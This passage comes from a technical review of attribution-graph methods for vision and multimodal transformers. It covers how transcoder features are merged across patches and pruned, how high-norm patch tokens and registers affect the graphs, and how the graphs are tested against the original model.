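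The transcoders also have to be trained, but only once per model. A group of six took about ten hours on one H100, so the 32 for FLUX.1[schnell] needed roughly 60 hours. Cross-layer transcoders take more compute. Draye and colleagues trained one for a billion-parameter language model in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours.

Graphs for 51 image targets had a median of 10,356 nodes and 1.4 million edges before merging and pruning. The budget limits each graph to 1,000 feature nodes because each one needs a backward pass. The other nine tenths of the nodes are errors and inputs at individual tokens. Graphs for text targets had a median of 4,092 nodes.

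To see whether 1,000 passes were enough, Mazur and colleagues built graphs for 30 targets using 500 and 1,500 passes. Tripling the number of passes roughly doubled the average size of the pruned graph, from 317 to 652 nodes, but only slightly improved its agreement with the effects of removing features from the original model. They chose 1,000 as a value in between.

The comparison may understate what a larger budget adds. The agreement test uses only the 30 most influential features in each graph, while the extra passes go mostly to features with lower scores. A longer search could therefore add many weaker routes without changing the test result much. Knowing how much the truncation errors shrank would also have been useful.

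A pass through ViT-B/16 should take much less compute than one through FLUX.1, because it involves 197 tokens instead of 1,536 and vectors a quarter as wide. If each pass took a hundredth of a second, all 277,376 passes would take about 46 minutes. For a small encoder, storing and reading the complete graph could therefore be harder than computing it.

### How language-model tools select nodes

Ameisen and colleagues usually build the complete graph before pruning it. They run a backward pass for every active feature, so the compute required grows linearly with the number of active features. This is practical on a short prompt, and it avoids losing features that a search would have ranked too low early on.

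For longer prompts, they use a search much like DifFRACT's. It starts from the model's likely next tokens, repeatedly expands the k most influential nodes, and stops at a set number of nodes. The influence calculation treats unexpanded nodes as errors, so the ranking uses their shares and avoids the bias towards sources of strongly active features. Hanna and colleagues built a similar limit into their library, circuit-tracer, because longer inputs slow tracing and make the table of edges too large to store.

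A language-model graph starts from the output instead of a single feature. Circuit-tracer begins with the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability, and weights each feature's influence by the tokens' probabilities. For an image classifier, one could start from either a single feature or the score of the predicted class. All routes to the class score end at [CLS], so the first backward pass would spread from [CLS] to every patch it attended to, and the budget would have to cover the whole image.

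## Grouping positions and pruning the graph

Even with a limited search, DifFRACT's graph for an image target is far too large to read. Many nodes represent the same thing at different patches, so researchers first merge these nodes, then prune whatever has little influence on the target.

### Summing the copies of a feature

Mazur and colleagues merge all the copies of a feature into one node and call this position aggregation. The merged node's edge to the target is the signed sum of the copies' edges:

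$$\bar{E}_{s \to \text{target}} = \sum_{p} E_{(s,p) \to \text{target}}$$

In the three-patch example, the fur feature contributed 0.40 from the muzzle and 1.05 from the ear, so the merged "fur" node contributes 1.45. Mazur and colleagues also merge each layer's reconstruction errors into one node, each layer's truncation errors into another, and all the input embeddings into a third kind of node, separately for the image and text streams. The target remains a single feature at a single position. Merging only regroups the terms of a sum, so the total attribution doesn't change.

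Each merged node keeps an activation map, which lists the positions where the feature is active and how strongly. The maps play no part in the calculations, but they help people interpret the graph. For the prompt "A red house on the left and a blue car on the right", Mazur and colleagues traced a feature that is active on red regions. The graph contained three location features for "left" and none of those for "right". When they swapped the two objects in the prompt, the graph contained the "right" features instead. The maps showed that each set was active on the phrase for the red object and its location word, which explains why the location in the graph followed the red object. (These maps cover words, but maps for image features work the same way.)

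Merging reduced the average number of nodes by a factor of about 12 for image targets and 6 for text targets. Most of the reduction came from the error and input nodes, which dropped from thousands to at most about 60. Few features merged, because the search had rarely expanded several copies of the same one. Merging features would shrink a complete graph of a small image encoder much more, because that graph would contain every copy.

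### What a signed sum can hide

Suppose the target is a feature for "dog on the left", and the fur feature is active on both sides of the image. Fur on the left contributes +5 to the target and fur on the right contributes −5. The merged node's edge to the target is 0, so fur appears to play no part, although removing it from the left side alone would lower the target's preactivation by 5 in the frozen network. The activation map would show fur on both sides but not the opposing contributions, because it only records activations.

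Mazur and colleagues say that cancellation doesn't appear to be the main limitation in their case studies, but they don't report how often it happened. Few features in their graphs had several copies to merge, so features had little opportunity to cancel. Errors had far more, because each merged error node sums signed errors from up to 1,024 image positions. The error nodes' share of about 30% in image-target graphs is therefore a net figure, and the individual errors could be larger but partly cancel because they have opposite signs.

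One low-overhead remedy would be to store two numbers for each merged edge, the sum of the positive contributions and the sum of the negative ones. The fur node would then have +5 and −5 instead of 0. Another would be to keep a contribution map alongside the activation map. DifFRACT does not include either of these proposals.

Merging can also create paths that don't exist in the unmerged graph. Suppose fur on a dog's ear activates a "dog's ear" feature at the muzzle, but this copy of the feature has no effect on the target. A second dog in the background activates another copy, which does contribute to the target. No path leads from the first dog's fur to the target, but merging turns the two copies into one node, with an edge from fur and an edge to the target. The influence calculation treats this as a real path. Before claiming that one feature acts through another, a researcher should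 check in the unmerged graph that the path enters and leaves the same copy.

A merged node's map can also cover more patches than its edges do, because Mazur and colleagues move unexpanded copies into truncation-error nodes before merging. If a sky feature is active on a hundred patches and the search expanded three of them, the merged node's map shows all hundred, while its edges cover only those three.

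### Why merging comes after the search

Merging a feature's copies across patches before the search would save compute. One backward pass from the sum of their preactivations would give their combined incoming edges, so the search wouldn't need a separate pass for each patch.

If positions were merged before the search, the fur feature with contributions of +5 and −5 would have a score of 0, and the search would never expand it or find what activates it. Mazur and colleagues therefore search position by position and merge afterwards. But they prune the merged graph, where the feature's direct edge to the target is 0, so pruning will probably remove it unless it also acts through other features. It remains available in the unmerged graph.

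### Averaging over patches

Ding and colleagues merge positions differently in their circuits for CLIP and DINOv2. They average each feature's activation over the image patches, so a feature has one activation per image. This is not just the signed sum on another scale. If a feature has activation z_p and virtual weight w_p at each of P patches, its total contribution is

$$\sum_p z_p w_p = P\,\bar{z}\,\bar{w} + \sum_p (z_p - \bar{z})(w_p - \bar{w})$$

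where the bars mark averages over patches. A calculation that uses only the average activation and one weight can't include the second term, which depends on whether the feature is active at the patches that matter most to the target. In the three-patch example, the fur activations are 2, 3 and 0, and the virtual weights are 0.20, 0.35 and 0.05. The averages give 3 × 1.667 × 0.20 = 1.00, but the true total is 1.45. The missing 0.45 arises because the fur feature is strongest on the ear, which is also the patch that the muzzle attends to most.

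Averaging also favours features that cover a large area. In an image with 49 patches, a feature that activates at 10 on one patch and 0 on the others averages 0.20. A background feature that activates at only 0.5 on every patch averages 0.50, so it ranks higher.

Grouping positions makes the graph much smaller. With k = 1,024, about 2% of a layer's features can be active at one token. Ding and colleagues found that about 5% were active anywhere in an image, or roughly 29,500 across CLIP's 12 layers, so an active feature typically occurs at around 20 of the 50 tokens. Their images were simple icons, and features may repeat less in photographs.

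### Circuits for abstract concepts

Ding and colleagues wanted to know how an image model recognises something that has no fixed appearance, such as anger. They hypothesised that the model relies on concrete cues that conventionally stand for the concept, such as fire or an upset face. They call this metonymic grounding, after metonymy, the use of one thing to stand for a related one.

The dataset contains 269,610 icons for 1,355 words that people had rated as fairly abstract but easy to picture. A language model listed the cues visible in the icons and marked which ones appeared in each icon. It also sorted the cues into four types: perceptual (such as colours and shapes), objects, abstract meanings and written text. Most icons don't contain the word they represent, but one smaller group shows it with other pictures and another shows it almost alone. Ding and colleagues traced 1,000 images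 from each of the three groups.

For each image, they trace backwards from the score of the target concept and keep only positive edges. A measure called MassFlow then distributes credit. The target starts with 1, and each node passes its credit back to its sources in proportion to their positive edges:

$$\mathrm{MF}(s) = \sum_t \frac{E^+_{s \to t}}{\sum_{s'} E^+_{s' \to t}}\, \mathrm{MF}(t)$$

E⁺ is the edge if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose "dog's face" receives 1.5 from "dog's ear", 0.5 from "whisker" and −0.5 from "fur", and "dog's ear" receives 0.8 from "fur" alone. "Dog's ear" gets a MassFlow of 0.75, "whisker" gets 0.25, and "fur" gets 0.75 through "dog's ear". The values add up to 1.75 because the same credit is counted at each step along a path.

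The negative edge from "fur" doesn't affect these numbers, and a feature that only suppresses the target would be missing altogether. That can be a serious omission. In DifFRACT's graph for a cat feature, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that is most active on the word "dog" and has many negative edges, so a circuit built from positive edges would leave it out.

The circuits had 162 nodes on average, with a range of 16 to 643. To label the nodes, Ding and colleagues measured how closely each feature's activation tracked the presence of each listed cue across many icons. For a given icon, they then used only cues that the language model had marked as present as labels. This avoids absurd labels, but every label then matches something in the picture, so a plausible label is weak evidence about the feature.

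In CLIP, MassFlow was highest at layers 0–1 and 4–5 and fell sharply after layer 6. Perceptual features had the largest share at every layer, but the shares of the other three types grew with depth. Averaging may have contributed to this result, since colours and simple shapes often cover more patches than objects do. When an icon consisted mainly of the written target word, some CLIP paths went from perceptual features to text features. DINOv2 had a similar distribution over layers but much weaker text routes, which is unsurprising for a model trained without text. DINOv2 has no text embeddings to compare images with, so Ding and colleagues constructed a target, for example from the average embedding of a concept's reference icons.

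Human annotators then judged 300 links between a cue with high MassFlow and its target concept. Among those with a majority verdict, 45.6% were metonymic, and 74.6% were either metonymic or specific in some other way, compared with 22.9% for cues paired with the wrong target. The cues in the circuits are therefore usually relevant to the concept.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether the circuits simply reflect words that often occur together in training captions. The correlation between a cue's MassFlow and its association with the target in captions was only 0.06 to 0.08, so they conclude that these associations don't explain the circuits. But errors in the automatic labels would also weaken the correlation, so this result is less decisive than the annotators' judgments.

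The published formulas leave unclear whether the edges include attention, which matters for tracing information between patches. The main text defines an edge as the source's activation times a gradient, which could include paths through attention. The appendix reduces that gradient to the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector, which covers only the residual path at a single token. For attention, it cites the derivation by Dunefsky and colleagues. CLIP takes its answer from [CLS], so if the edges contain only dot products, the graph would give patch features a direct edge to the answer that doesn't exist in the network.

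### Grouping similar features by hand

Merging positions still leaves many features with nearly the same meaning. Ameisen and colleagues combine these by hand into supernodes. In their acronym example, three features responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes, so they became one supernode.

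Supernodes partly make up for features that are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that their language model completed with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some.

Depending on the question, Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar edges. They prefer to group features that promote each other and affect later nodes in the same direction. Automatic clustering of decoder vectors or of the graph's edges couldn't produce all the groups they needed, so they grouped features manually. They note that this takes a lot of work, probably loses information, and makes circuits harder to compare across prompts.

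Both multimodal studies also rely on people to group features. In Yang and colleagues' study, experts group features with similar functions in the language part of a vision–language model. In DifFRACT, a supernode usually contains two to six features that are active on the same tokens.

The rule about direction would be a useful check before merging image-patch positions. The fur copies that contribute +5 and −5 break this rule, so they belong in separate nodes. Supernodes that combine features from different layers can also create loops. If a group contains features from layers 3 and 7, a layer-5 feature can both receive from it and contribute to it. It is safer to calculate influence before forming such groups.

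### Grouping by image region

Neither Ding and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues group nodes by image region, and DifFRACT's position aggregation doesn't either. What follows is a proposal. Divide the patches into regions, such as "dog", "ball" and "background", using a segmentation mask or boxes drawn by hand. Then merge copies of a feature only within a region. The edge from feature s in region R to feature t in region Q is

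$$E_{(s,R) \to (t,Q)} = \sum_{j \in R} \sum_{i \in Q} E_{(s,j) \to (t,i)}$$

Grouping patches by region also preserves the total attribution. Treating the whole image as one region gives DifFRACT's merged features, and treating each patch as its own region gives the original graph. If the regions are the left and right halves of the image, the fur contributions of +5 and −5 stay separate. Contributions can still cancel within a region, but the researcher can divide that region further.

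Three regions would at most triple the merged feature nodes and multiply the edges between them by nine. It would be best to draw the regions before looking at the graph, so that the hoped-for result doesn't influence the boundaries. A region describes only where the tokens are, not what information attention has brought to them from elsewhere.

The [CLS] token should have its own group. The same transcoder normally processes [CLS] and the patches, so one feature can be active at both. Merging the two copies of the feature would hide the attention step that links the patch to the output.

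### Pruning the merged graph

Mazur and colleagues prune nodes first and then edges. They calculate each node's influence on the target from the merged graph, rank the features and the input node by influence, and keep the fewest nodes whose influences add up to at least 80% of the total. For example, if five features have influences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.15, the total is 2.5, and 80% of that is 2.0. The first two add up to only 1.6, so they keep the third as well and prune the last two.

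They then recalculate the influences and score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the receiving node's input by that node's influence on the target. For example, an edge that supplies 40% of the input to a node with an influence of 0.5 scores 0.2. They keep the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total score.

Error nodes are exempt from node pruning because removing them would make it impossible to tell whether a gap in the attribution came from pruning or from the parts of the model that the features don't explain. Mazur and colleagues also apply both thresholds to the image and text streams separately, because pruning from a single ranking could remove nearly all the features of one stream at some depths. Separate thresholds for [CLS] and the patches would similarly be worth trying in an image encoder.

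The median sizes at each stage were:

| Stage | Nodes, image targets | Edges, image targets | Nodes, text targets | Edges, text targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node per position | 10,356 | 1,442,714 | 4,092 | 1,302,581 |
| After merging | 900 | 272,805 | 1,010 | 421,750 |
| After pruning | 310 | 16,297 | 493 | 61,240 |

Across all targets, pruning cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 2.4 and the number of edges by a factor of about 10. Image targets end up with smaller graphs because a few features account for most of the influence, so fewer are needed to reach 80%. Even 310 nodes are too many to study one by one, and Mazur and colleagues inspected only 50 to 100 in each graph.

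Pruning seems to make the graph only slightly less accurate. The average gap between the sum of a target's incoming edges and the quantity they should explain rose from 7.9% to 12.4% for image targets, and from 5.1% to 9.1% for text targets. The gap shrank for some targets, but only because removing contributions happened to offset an earlier shortfall, so a smaller gap doesn't always mean a better explanation.

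This measure covers only edges that enter the target directly. Pruning half the inputs to an intermediate feature makes the explanation of that feature much worse but doesn't change the measure. Checking the same gap at every important node would detect more of these losses.

Features also explain less of the target than an 80% threshold might suggest. The threshold limits how much of the features' influence pruning removes, but it can't recover what the error nodes contain. In the pruned graphs for image targets, features account for an average of 46% of the target, errors 30% and input embeddings 12%, with discarded contributions making up the rest. For text targets, features account for 84%.

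Ameisen and colleagues use a completeness score that does look beyond the target. It measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features instead of errors, and it counts pruned nodes as errors. For one acronym prompt in a language model, the results were:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
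| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Reducing the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.04, while reducing it from 0.80 to 0.70 removes only 28 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.12. The best threshold for image patches may differ, so it makes sense to try several and check whether the main paths remain.

The order of merging and pruning also matters. A sky feature on a hundred patches could have a large total influence, but so little on each patch that pruning would remove every copy. Merging first protects widespread features like this one, but makes pruning more likely to remove features whose contributions cancel.

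### Choosing a grouping for the question

The signed sum is a good starting point for finding which features take part in a computation on one image, preferably with positive and negative contributions stored separately. Averaging is more useful for comparing many images. A dog may appear at different patches in each photograph, but averaged features still line up across images, unlike nodes tied to patch numbers. Averaging let Ding and colleagues compare 3,000 circuits.

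To find where a feature acts, a researcher needs its contribution at each patch, not just its activation map. A single backward pass computes these contributions for the target's direct sources without rebuilding the whole graph.

Studying how regions interact, such as whether information from the ball affects what the model computes on the dog, requires separate nodes for each region. If the regions aren't obvious in advance, one can first use the merged graph to pick out a handful of features and then examine their nodes on individual patches. Ten features active on twenty patches each would give 200 nodes to examine.

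## Finding which part of the image a feature depends on

If a "dog" feature is active on a patch of grass, the pixels that activated it may be somewhere else, because earlier attention layers have mixed information between patches. People usually interpret a feature by looking at the image crops where it is most active. This works when the activation and its cause are in the same patch, but otherwise it can produce a wrong label.

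### Three maps of one feature

The simplest map is the activation map, which gives the feature's activation at every patch. The transcoder already computes these activations, and Mazur and colleagues store them with each merged node.

The other two maps explain one copy of the feature, at a patch that the researcher chooses. The direct map shows how much each patch contributes to that copy without passing through any MLP. Let r_p be the vector that enters the first layer at patch p, and g_p its gradient in the frozen backward pass. The contribution is

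$$D_p = r_p^\top g_p$$

which is the edge from that patch's input node to the target.

The total map also includes whatever passes through intermediate features. To compute it, keep the same features active but let their activations rise and fall with their inputs. Each active feature is then linear in what it receives, apart from a constant. A backward pass that runs through the transcoders as well as around them gives a new gradient G_p, and the total contribution is

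$$T_p = r_p^\top G_p$$

For a graph that already exists, the influence matrix offers an unsigned alternative, provided one calculates it before merging the input nodes.

Suppose a "dog nearby" feature has an activation of 2.0 on the grass patch. It receives input from a "dog's face" feature on the muzzle patch, which has an activation of 1.2 and adds 2.0 to the target for each unit. The starting vectors of the muzzle, ear and grass contribute 0.5, 0.9 and −0.1 to "dog's face", and a constant of −0.1 makes up the rest. The maps for "dog nearby" are then:

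| Patch | Activation map | Direct map | Through "dog's face" | Total map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Ear | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Grass | 2.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

The totals add up to 3.2, and constants of −1.2 bring the target to 2.0. The grass ranks first in both the activation map and the direct map, although the grass pixels contribute almost nothing overall.

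The direct map alone is a poor guide to late features, which receive most of their input through other features.

The total map also misses some effects. The frozen network treats reconstruction errors as constants, but in the original network they depend on the image. If the transcoders reproduce a region badly, the map will understate that region's importance. Because attention is frozen, the map also leaves out patches that only attract attention, such as the ear in the ear-outline example. Covering patches and rerunning the original network would include both effects.

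### How often activation and cause separate

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) compared where a feature is active with the patches that drive it. They trained one sparse autoencoder per layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14 on 500 million patches from ImageNet. For each feature, they divided its activation backwards among its inputs, layer by layer, until they reached the image patches, using the rules of an existing method called AttnLRP. They call the result the feature's effective receptive field. It is a kind of total map, but it has no error nodes because it runs through the original MLPs.

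One of their features, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor. The map instead highlighted some spilled pills, and the feature was active only when the image also contained a frowning face. Another feature seemed to detect open mouths, but it was active only when the image also showed eyes and a nose, so they relabelled it "roaring face".

The maps were tested by inserting patches into a blank image in order of importance and measuring how quickly the feature's activation returned. The AttnLRP ranking restored the activation faster than a ranking by activation did. It also did better than other attribution methods, namely Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and plain gradients.

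This is good evidence that the maps find useful patches, but "causal" is a strong word for it. The test shows that certain patches are enough to bring a feature back, but it doesn't show that the feature needs them. It also uses mostly blank images, which are unlike anything in the training data. The same three researchers are more careful in a later paper, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), where they describe the insertion test as a proxy for sufficiency and report that the maps "generally" do better. To get one number per patch, they take the length of a vector of attributions, so their maps can't separate patches that raise a feature from patches that lower it.

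Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand, looking for cases where the most active patches and the map disagreed. Before layer 9, such features were rare, and all of them were active only at [CLS]. Their share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. So in this sample, the activation map was usually a fair guide, even late in the network.

I would not lean on the 14% for other models.

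The figure is based on judgements by eye. The first 100 features also may not be typical, because these were Matryoshka autoencoders, whose training pushes the broadest features to the front of the dictionary.

Features that are most active on different patches from the ones they depend on tend to be abstract. Kim and colleagues describe a layer-22 feature for "three". The patches where it is most active look arbitrary, but the maps highlight three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third.

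An activation map can't show any patches for a feature at [CLS]. A total map still works, and for one [CLS] feature it highlighted green areas across the whole scene. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) instead uses gradients to link [CLS] features to patch features. This helps distinguish features that are active on nearly the same regions but represent different properties.

Some features are active everywhere except on the object they depend on. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on DINOv2-B. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features was active around the animal but not on it. Masking the animal made the feature disappear, so the feature depends on the animal, even though its activation map would suggest that the model recognises rabbits by their background.

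### Patches that store something else

In the cases so far, a patch token contains information from elsewhere alongside its own, but some patch tokens seem to lose most of their local content. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes such tokens in DINOv2-g, the largest DINOv2 model. Most of the model's output tokens had a norm (vector length) below 100, but 2.37% had one above 150. These high-norm tokens appeared from around layer 15 of 40, mostly in patches of uniform background that resembled their neighbours.

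A linear classifier identified a normal token's position in the grid 41.7% of the time, and a high-norm token's position 22.8% of the time. High-norm tokens held more information about the whole image. A classifier given a single patch token named the aircraft model in a photograph with 79.1% accuracy when the token was high-norm and 17.1% when it was normal. Darcet and colleagues proposed that the network reuses redundant patches to store global information. They added registers, which are extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image and aren't used in the output. Models trained with registers no longer had high-norm patches.

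Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated much of this work on more models. The two studies found high-norm patches in these sizes (S, M, B, L, H and G run from small to giant):

| Model family | Darcet and colleagues | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | None | None |
| DINOv2 | L, H and G, not smaller | G, but not S or B |
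| OpenCLIP | B and L | B, H and G |
| DeiT-III | B and L | S, M and H |

Model size alone doesn't predict the problem. OpenCLIP-B, an open reproduction of the CLIP design at the Base size, had higher norms than the much larger OpenCLIP-H. Its high-norm tokens were also better than normal ones for classifying ImageNet photographs (69.5% accuracy compared with 59.2%). The evidence that these tokens lose local content was less consistent. Predictions of a token's position were correct slightly more often for high-norm tokens than for normal ones, but the wrong predictions were further off.

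In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) disagree about what these tokens contain, concluding that they carry texture and matter little. Removing the five most active features from them changed the final representation by 0.31%, compared with 48.17% for registers. But the experiments used DINOv2-S, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found no real outliers. Varma and colleagues selected the top 2.37% of tokens by norm, a rule that selects tokens in any model, whether or not it has outliers. Removing the five least active register features changed the representation almost as much (47.05%), so the 48.17% figure doesn't show that those particular features were important.

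### Where high-norm patches come from

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the high norms of some patches in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 to the MLP in layer 6. Fewer than ten of its neurons were consistently very active on these patches, and [CLS] attended strongly to them in the next layers. The outliers could be moved to any position, including an extra token outside the image, by copying the neurons' highest activation there and setting the neurons to zero elsewhere. Moving them to the extra token left ImageNet accuracy at 71.3%. Setting the neurons to zero everywhere lowered it by about 20%, so the network depends on having the high-norm vector somewhere.

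That explains how the outliers arise in a trained network, but not why training produces them. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, attribute them to a shortcut they call lazy aggregation. Labels describe the whole image and attention connects all patches, so the model can spread information about the object into the many background patches. They found that the patch most similar to [CLS] lay inside the object's bounding box 42.7% of the time for a standard vision transformer, 41.5% with registers and 68.4% for a ResNet, a convolutional network. Registers therefore removed the high norms but not the preference for background patches.

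In another test, Shi and colleagues masked the patches most similar to [CLS], and accuracy didn't fall even when more than half of the patches were masked. The model didn't need the pixels at those positions, even though the tokens there resembled [CLS]. The activation map and the total map differ in the same way.

The cause may differ in other models. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a robotics report, describes image tokens in the SigLIP encoder that attracted attention without holding content. It traces them to the position embeddings, one of which had a norm of 313 against an average of 22. As of October 2026, no agreed explanation covers all these models.

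### What a high-norm patch does to a graph

Suppose a patch of empty sky becomes an outlier in layer 6, and heads in later layers attend to it from all over the image. Every feature active at that patch can then have an edge to almost any later target, so the graph fills with edges from the sky. An activation map may also place a "dog" feature on the empty patch.

Those edges have two possible explanations. Attention may have brought information about the dog to the sky patch earlier, in which case tracing the patch's features further back will lead to the dog. Or the patch's vector may be nearly the same for every image, in which case the edges act like a constant and carry little information about this image. Comparing the features active on high-norm patches across several images helps to distinguish the two cases.

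High norms also weaken the patch's own content. If layer normalization divides by a standard deviation ten times the usual size, and the activation and attention weight stay the same, a "cloud" feature on the sky patch reaches other patches at a tenth of its usual strength.

The outliers may also make the transcoders less accurate. An MLP creates the outliers, so its transcoder has to reproduce a rare and very large output. If it fails, the sky patch gets a large error node with edges across the image. Merging positions, or averaging over them as Ding and colleagues do, would then hide which patch the error came from.

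### Handling these patches

The easiest precaution is to plot token norms at every layer for a few hundred images. If the norms form two separate groups, a threshold between them identifies the outliers. The right threshold depends on the model. Darcet and colleagues used 150 for DINOv2-g, and Jiang and colleagues used 75 for OpenCLIP. Checking how much attention each patch receives also helps, since Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches in DINOv2-L that received strong attention without having a high norm.

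A model trained with registers avoids most of the problem, and versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 with four registers are available. The registers then need their own group in the graph. Fel and colleagues found hundreds of features active only on registers, for properties such as lighting, motion blur and style, but just one active only on [CLS]. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (Drexlin, Hense and Dippel, 2026) reconstructed images from the four registers alone, which recovered some colour and texture but lost most of the objects. An edge from a register is therefore more likely to carry information about the look of the scene than about a particular object.

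Adding registers to an existing model takes more care. In *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) train a copy of the model with registers to match the original, without labels or full retraining. Inserting new tokens may not be enough. In the robotics project, the team added eight registers, but the outlier positions were unchanged early in training. The method of Jiang and colleagues needs no training, but it edits neurons inside an MLP that a transcoder would replace, so the transcoders would have to be trained on the edited network. In all these cases, the graph explains the modified model, not the original.

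If the original model is the one being studied, its high-norm patches can have their own group, as [CLS] does. The grouping should depend on the layer. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, a sky patch that becomes high-norm belongs with the sky up to the layer-6 MLP and with the high-norm group after it. When a target receives a large edge from the high-norm group, expanding the features behind that edge and computing their total maps shows whether the information came from the sky or from the dog.

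## Testing whether the graph matches the model

The edges into a target sum to the target's value whether the transcoders are good or bad, so testing a graph requires comparing it with the original network. It helps to know first how much of the target the graph covers.

### How much the features cover

For DifFRACT's 86 test targets, Mazur and colleagues divided the quantity to be explained (the target's preactivation minus its constant) among the parts of the pruned graph:

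| Mean share (%) | 51 image targets | 35 text targets |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 46.1 | 84.1 |
| Error nodes | 30.1 | 3.5 |
| Input embeddings | 11.9 | 5.9 |
| Contributions below the cut-offs | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| Removed by pruning | 4.4 | 5.8 |

The paper advises treating an image graph as an account of roughly half the target. The transcoders are probably one reason for the difference between the columns. The image-stream transcoders left 4–30% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with at most 1.1% for the text-stream transcoders. Truncation errors may also contribute.

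Suppose an image target has 50 to explain, which is close to the median. On average, features would supply about 23 of that and errors about 15. If the largest feature, "fur", contributes 8, that figure holds with attention frozen, whatever the errors contain. But fur may not be the main cause, because the errors contribute nearly twice as much and could all come from one thing that the transcoders have no feature for.

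Claims that something is absent are even weaker, because if the graph has no "ball" feature, information about the ball may still reach the target through error nodes on the ball's patches.

Explanations that trace more steps cover less of the target. If features supplied 46% of the input at every step, two-step paths that run only through features would cover about 21% of the target (0.46 × 0.46).

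The graph can support a claim about location even when the error share is large. Before we merge nodes, each error node belongs to one patch, so we can map the error contributions across the image. If 12 of the 15 come from patches on the dog, the target still depends mainly on tokens at those patches, although we don't know which of their properties matter. If the errors are spread over the whole image, the graph doesn't support a claim about location either.

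### Removing one feature at one patch

A stronger test is to remove a feature from the original model and see whether other features change as the graph predicts. Mazur and colleagues did this for all 86 targets, using the graphs from before merging and pruning. In each graph, they took the 30 features with the most influence on other features. They removed these one at a time by subtracting the feature's contribution to the MLP output at its own position only, without freezing attention or normalization. After each removal, they measured how much the preactivations of the other 29 features changed.

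The prediction for each pair is its entry in the influence matrix. This entry is a share with no units, so it can't be compared directly with a change in preactivation, and Mazur and colleagues used correlations instead. Spearman's correlation compares only how the predictions and the measured changes rank the pairs, while Pearson's measures how close the relationship is to a straight line and depends more on the largest values.

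| | Image targets | Text targets |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman, mean | 0.676 | 0.545 |
| Spearman, lowest to highest | 0.346–0.895 | 0.323–0.730 |
| Pearson, mean | 0.769 | 0.744 |

On 30 targets, Spearman's correlation was 0.658 with a search budget of 500 backward passes and 0.691 with 1,500. The median correlation was 0.64 for FLUX.1[dev] and 0.57 for SD3.5-medium. Ameisen and colleagues reported a mean of 0.72 for a language model in a similar test.

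These results are respectable, especially since the graphs are computed with attention frozen and the test lets it change. The predictions are most accurate for the strongest links. Among pairs with low or medium predicted influence, two pairs with nearly the same prediction can differ tenfold or more in their actual effect, so it makes sense to rely on the few strongest links and ignore the exact order of the rest.

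The correlations leave out several things that matter for tracing:

- They use absolute values, so a graph with every sign wrong would score just as well.
- Mazur and colleagues don't report how well a simpler predictor would do, such as the source feature's activation.
- The targets come from their case studies, so they aren't a random sample of features.
- Pairs at the same patch count together with pairs at different patches.

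The last point is the most serious here. A graph could predict effects within a patch well and effects between patches badly, and the combined correlation might still look good. Calculating the correlation separately for pairs at different patches would not require running the model again.

### Disrupting a circuit in an image encoder

Ding and colleagues tested whether the features in their CLIP circuits affect the model's answer, since agreement between features doesn't show this. The circuits link visible cues such as fire to abstract concepts such as anger. They ranked the paths in each circuit by strength and selected the features along the strongest paths until these held a set share of the total MassFlow. They then added random noise to the selected features' outputs at four scales.

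The measure was the negative log-likelihood of the target concept, which rises as the model gives that concept less probability. At noise scale 3, disturbing features with 50% of the MassFlow raised the negative log-likelihood by more than 2, so the probability fell about sevenfold.

At noise scale 4, disturbing the circuit features raised the negative log-likelihood by 1.45 when they held 10% of the MassFlow and by 3.40 when they held 90%. Disturbing the same number of randomly chosen features from outside the circuit never raised it by more than 0.0058.

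A gap of several hundred times is suspiciously large. About 95% of the features are inactive on any given image, and Ding and colleagues don't say that they restricted the random features to active ones. They apply the noise to a feature's contribution, which is its activation times its decoder vector. If the noise scales with that contribution, noise on an inactive feature does nothing, and adding noise to a random set would have almost no effect regardless of the circuit's quality. A fairer control would use active features from outside the circuit, with activations similar to those inside it.

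Ding and colleagues also ran the experiment in the other direction. They kept the circuit, disrupted everything else with noise, and then restored the outside features in order of activation. The table shows how much of the target's original score returned:

| Kept | Outside features restored | Share of score recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | None | Close to the level with everything disrupted |
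| Circuit | 3%, most active first | 0.504 |
| Circuit | 4%, most active first | 0.985 |
| Three control conditions | 4% | 0.223–0.241 |

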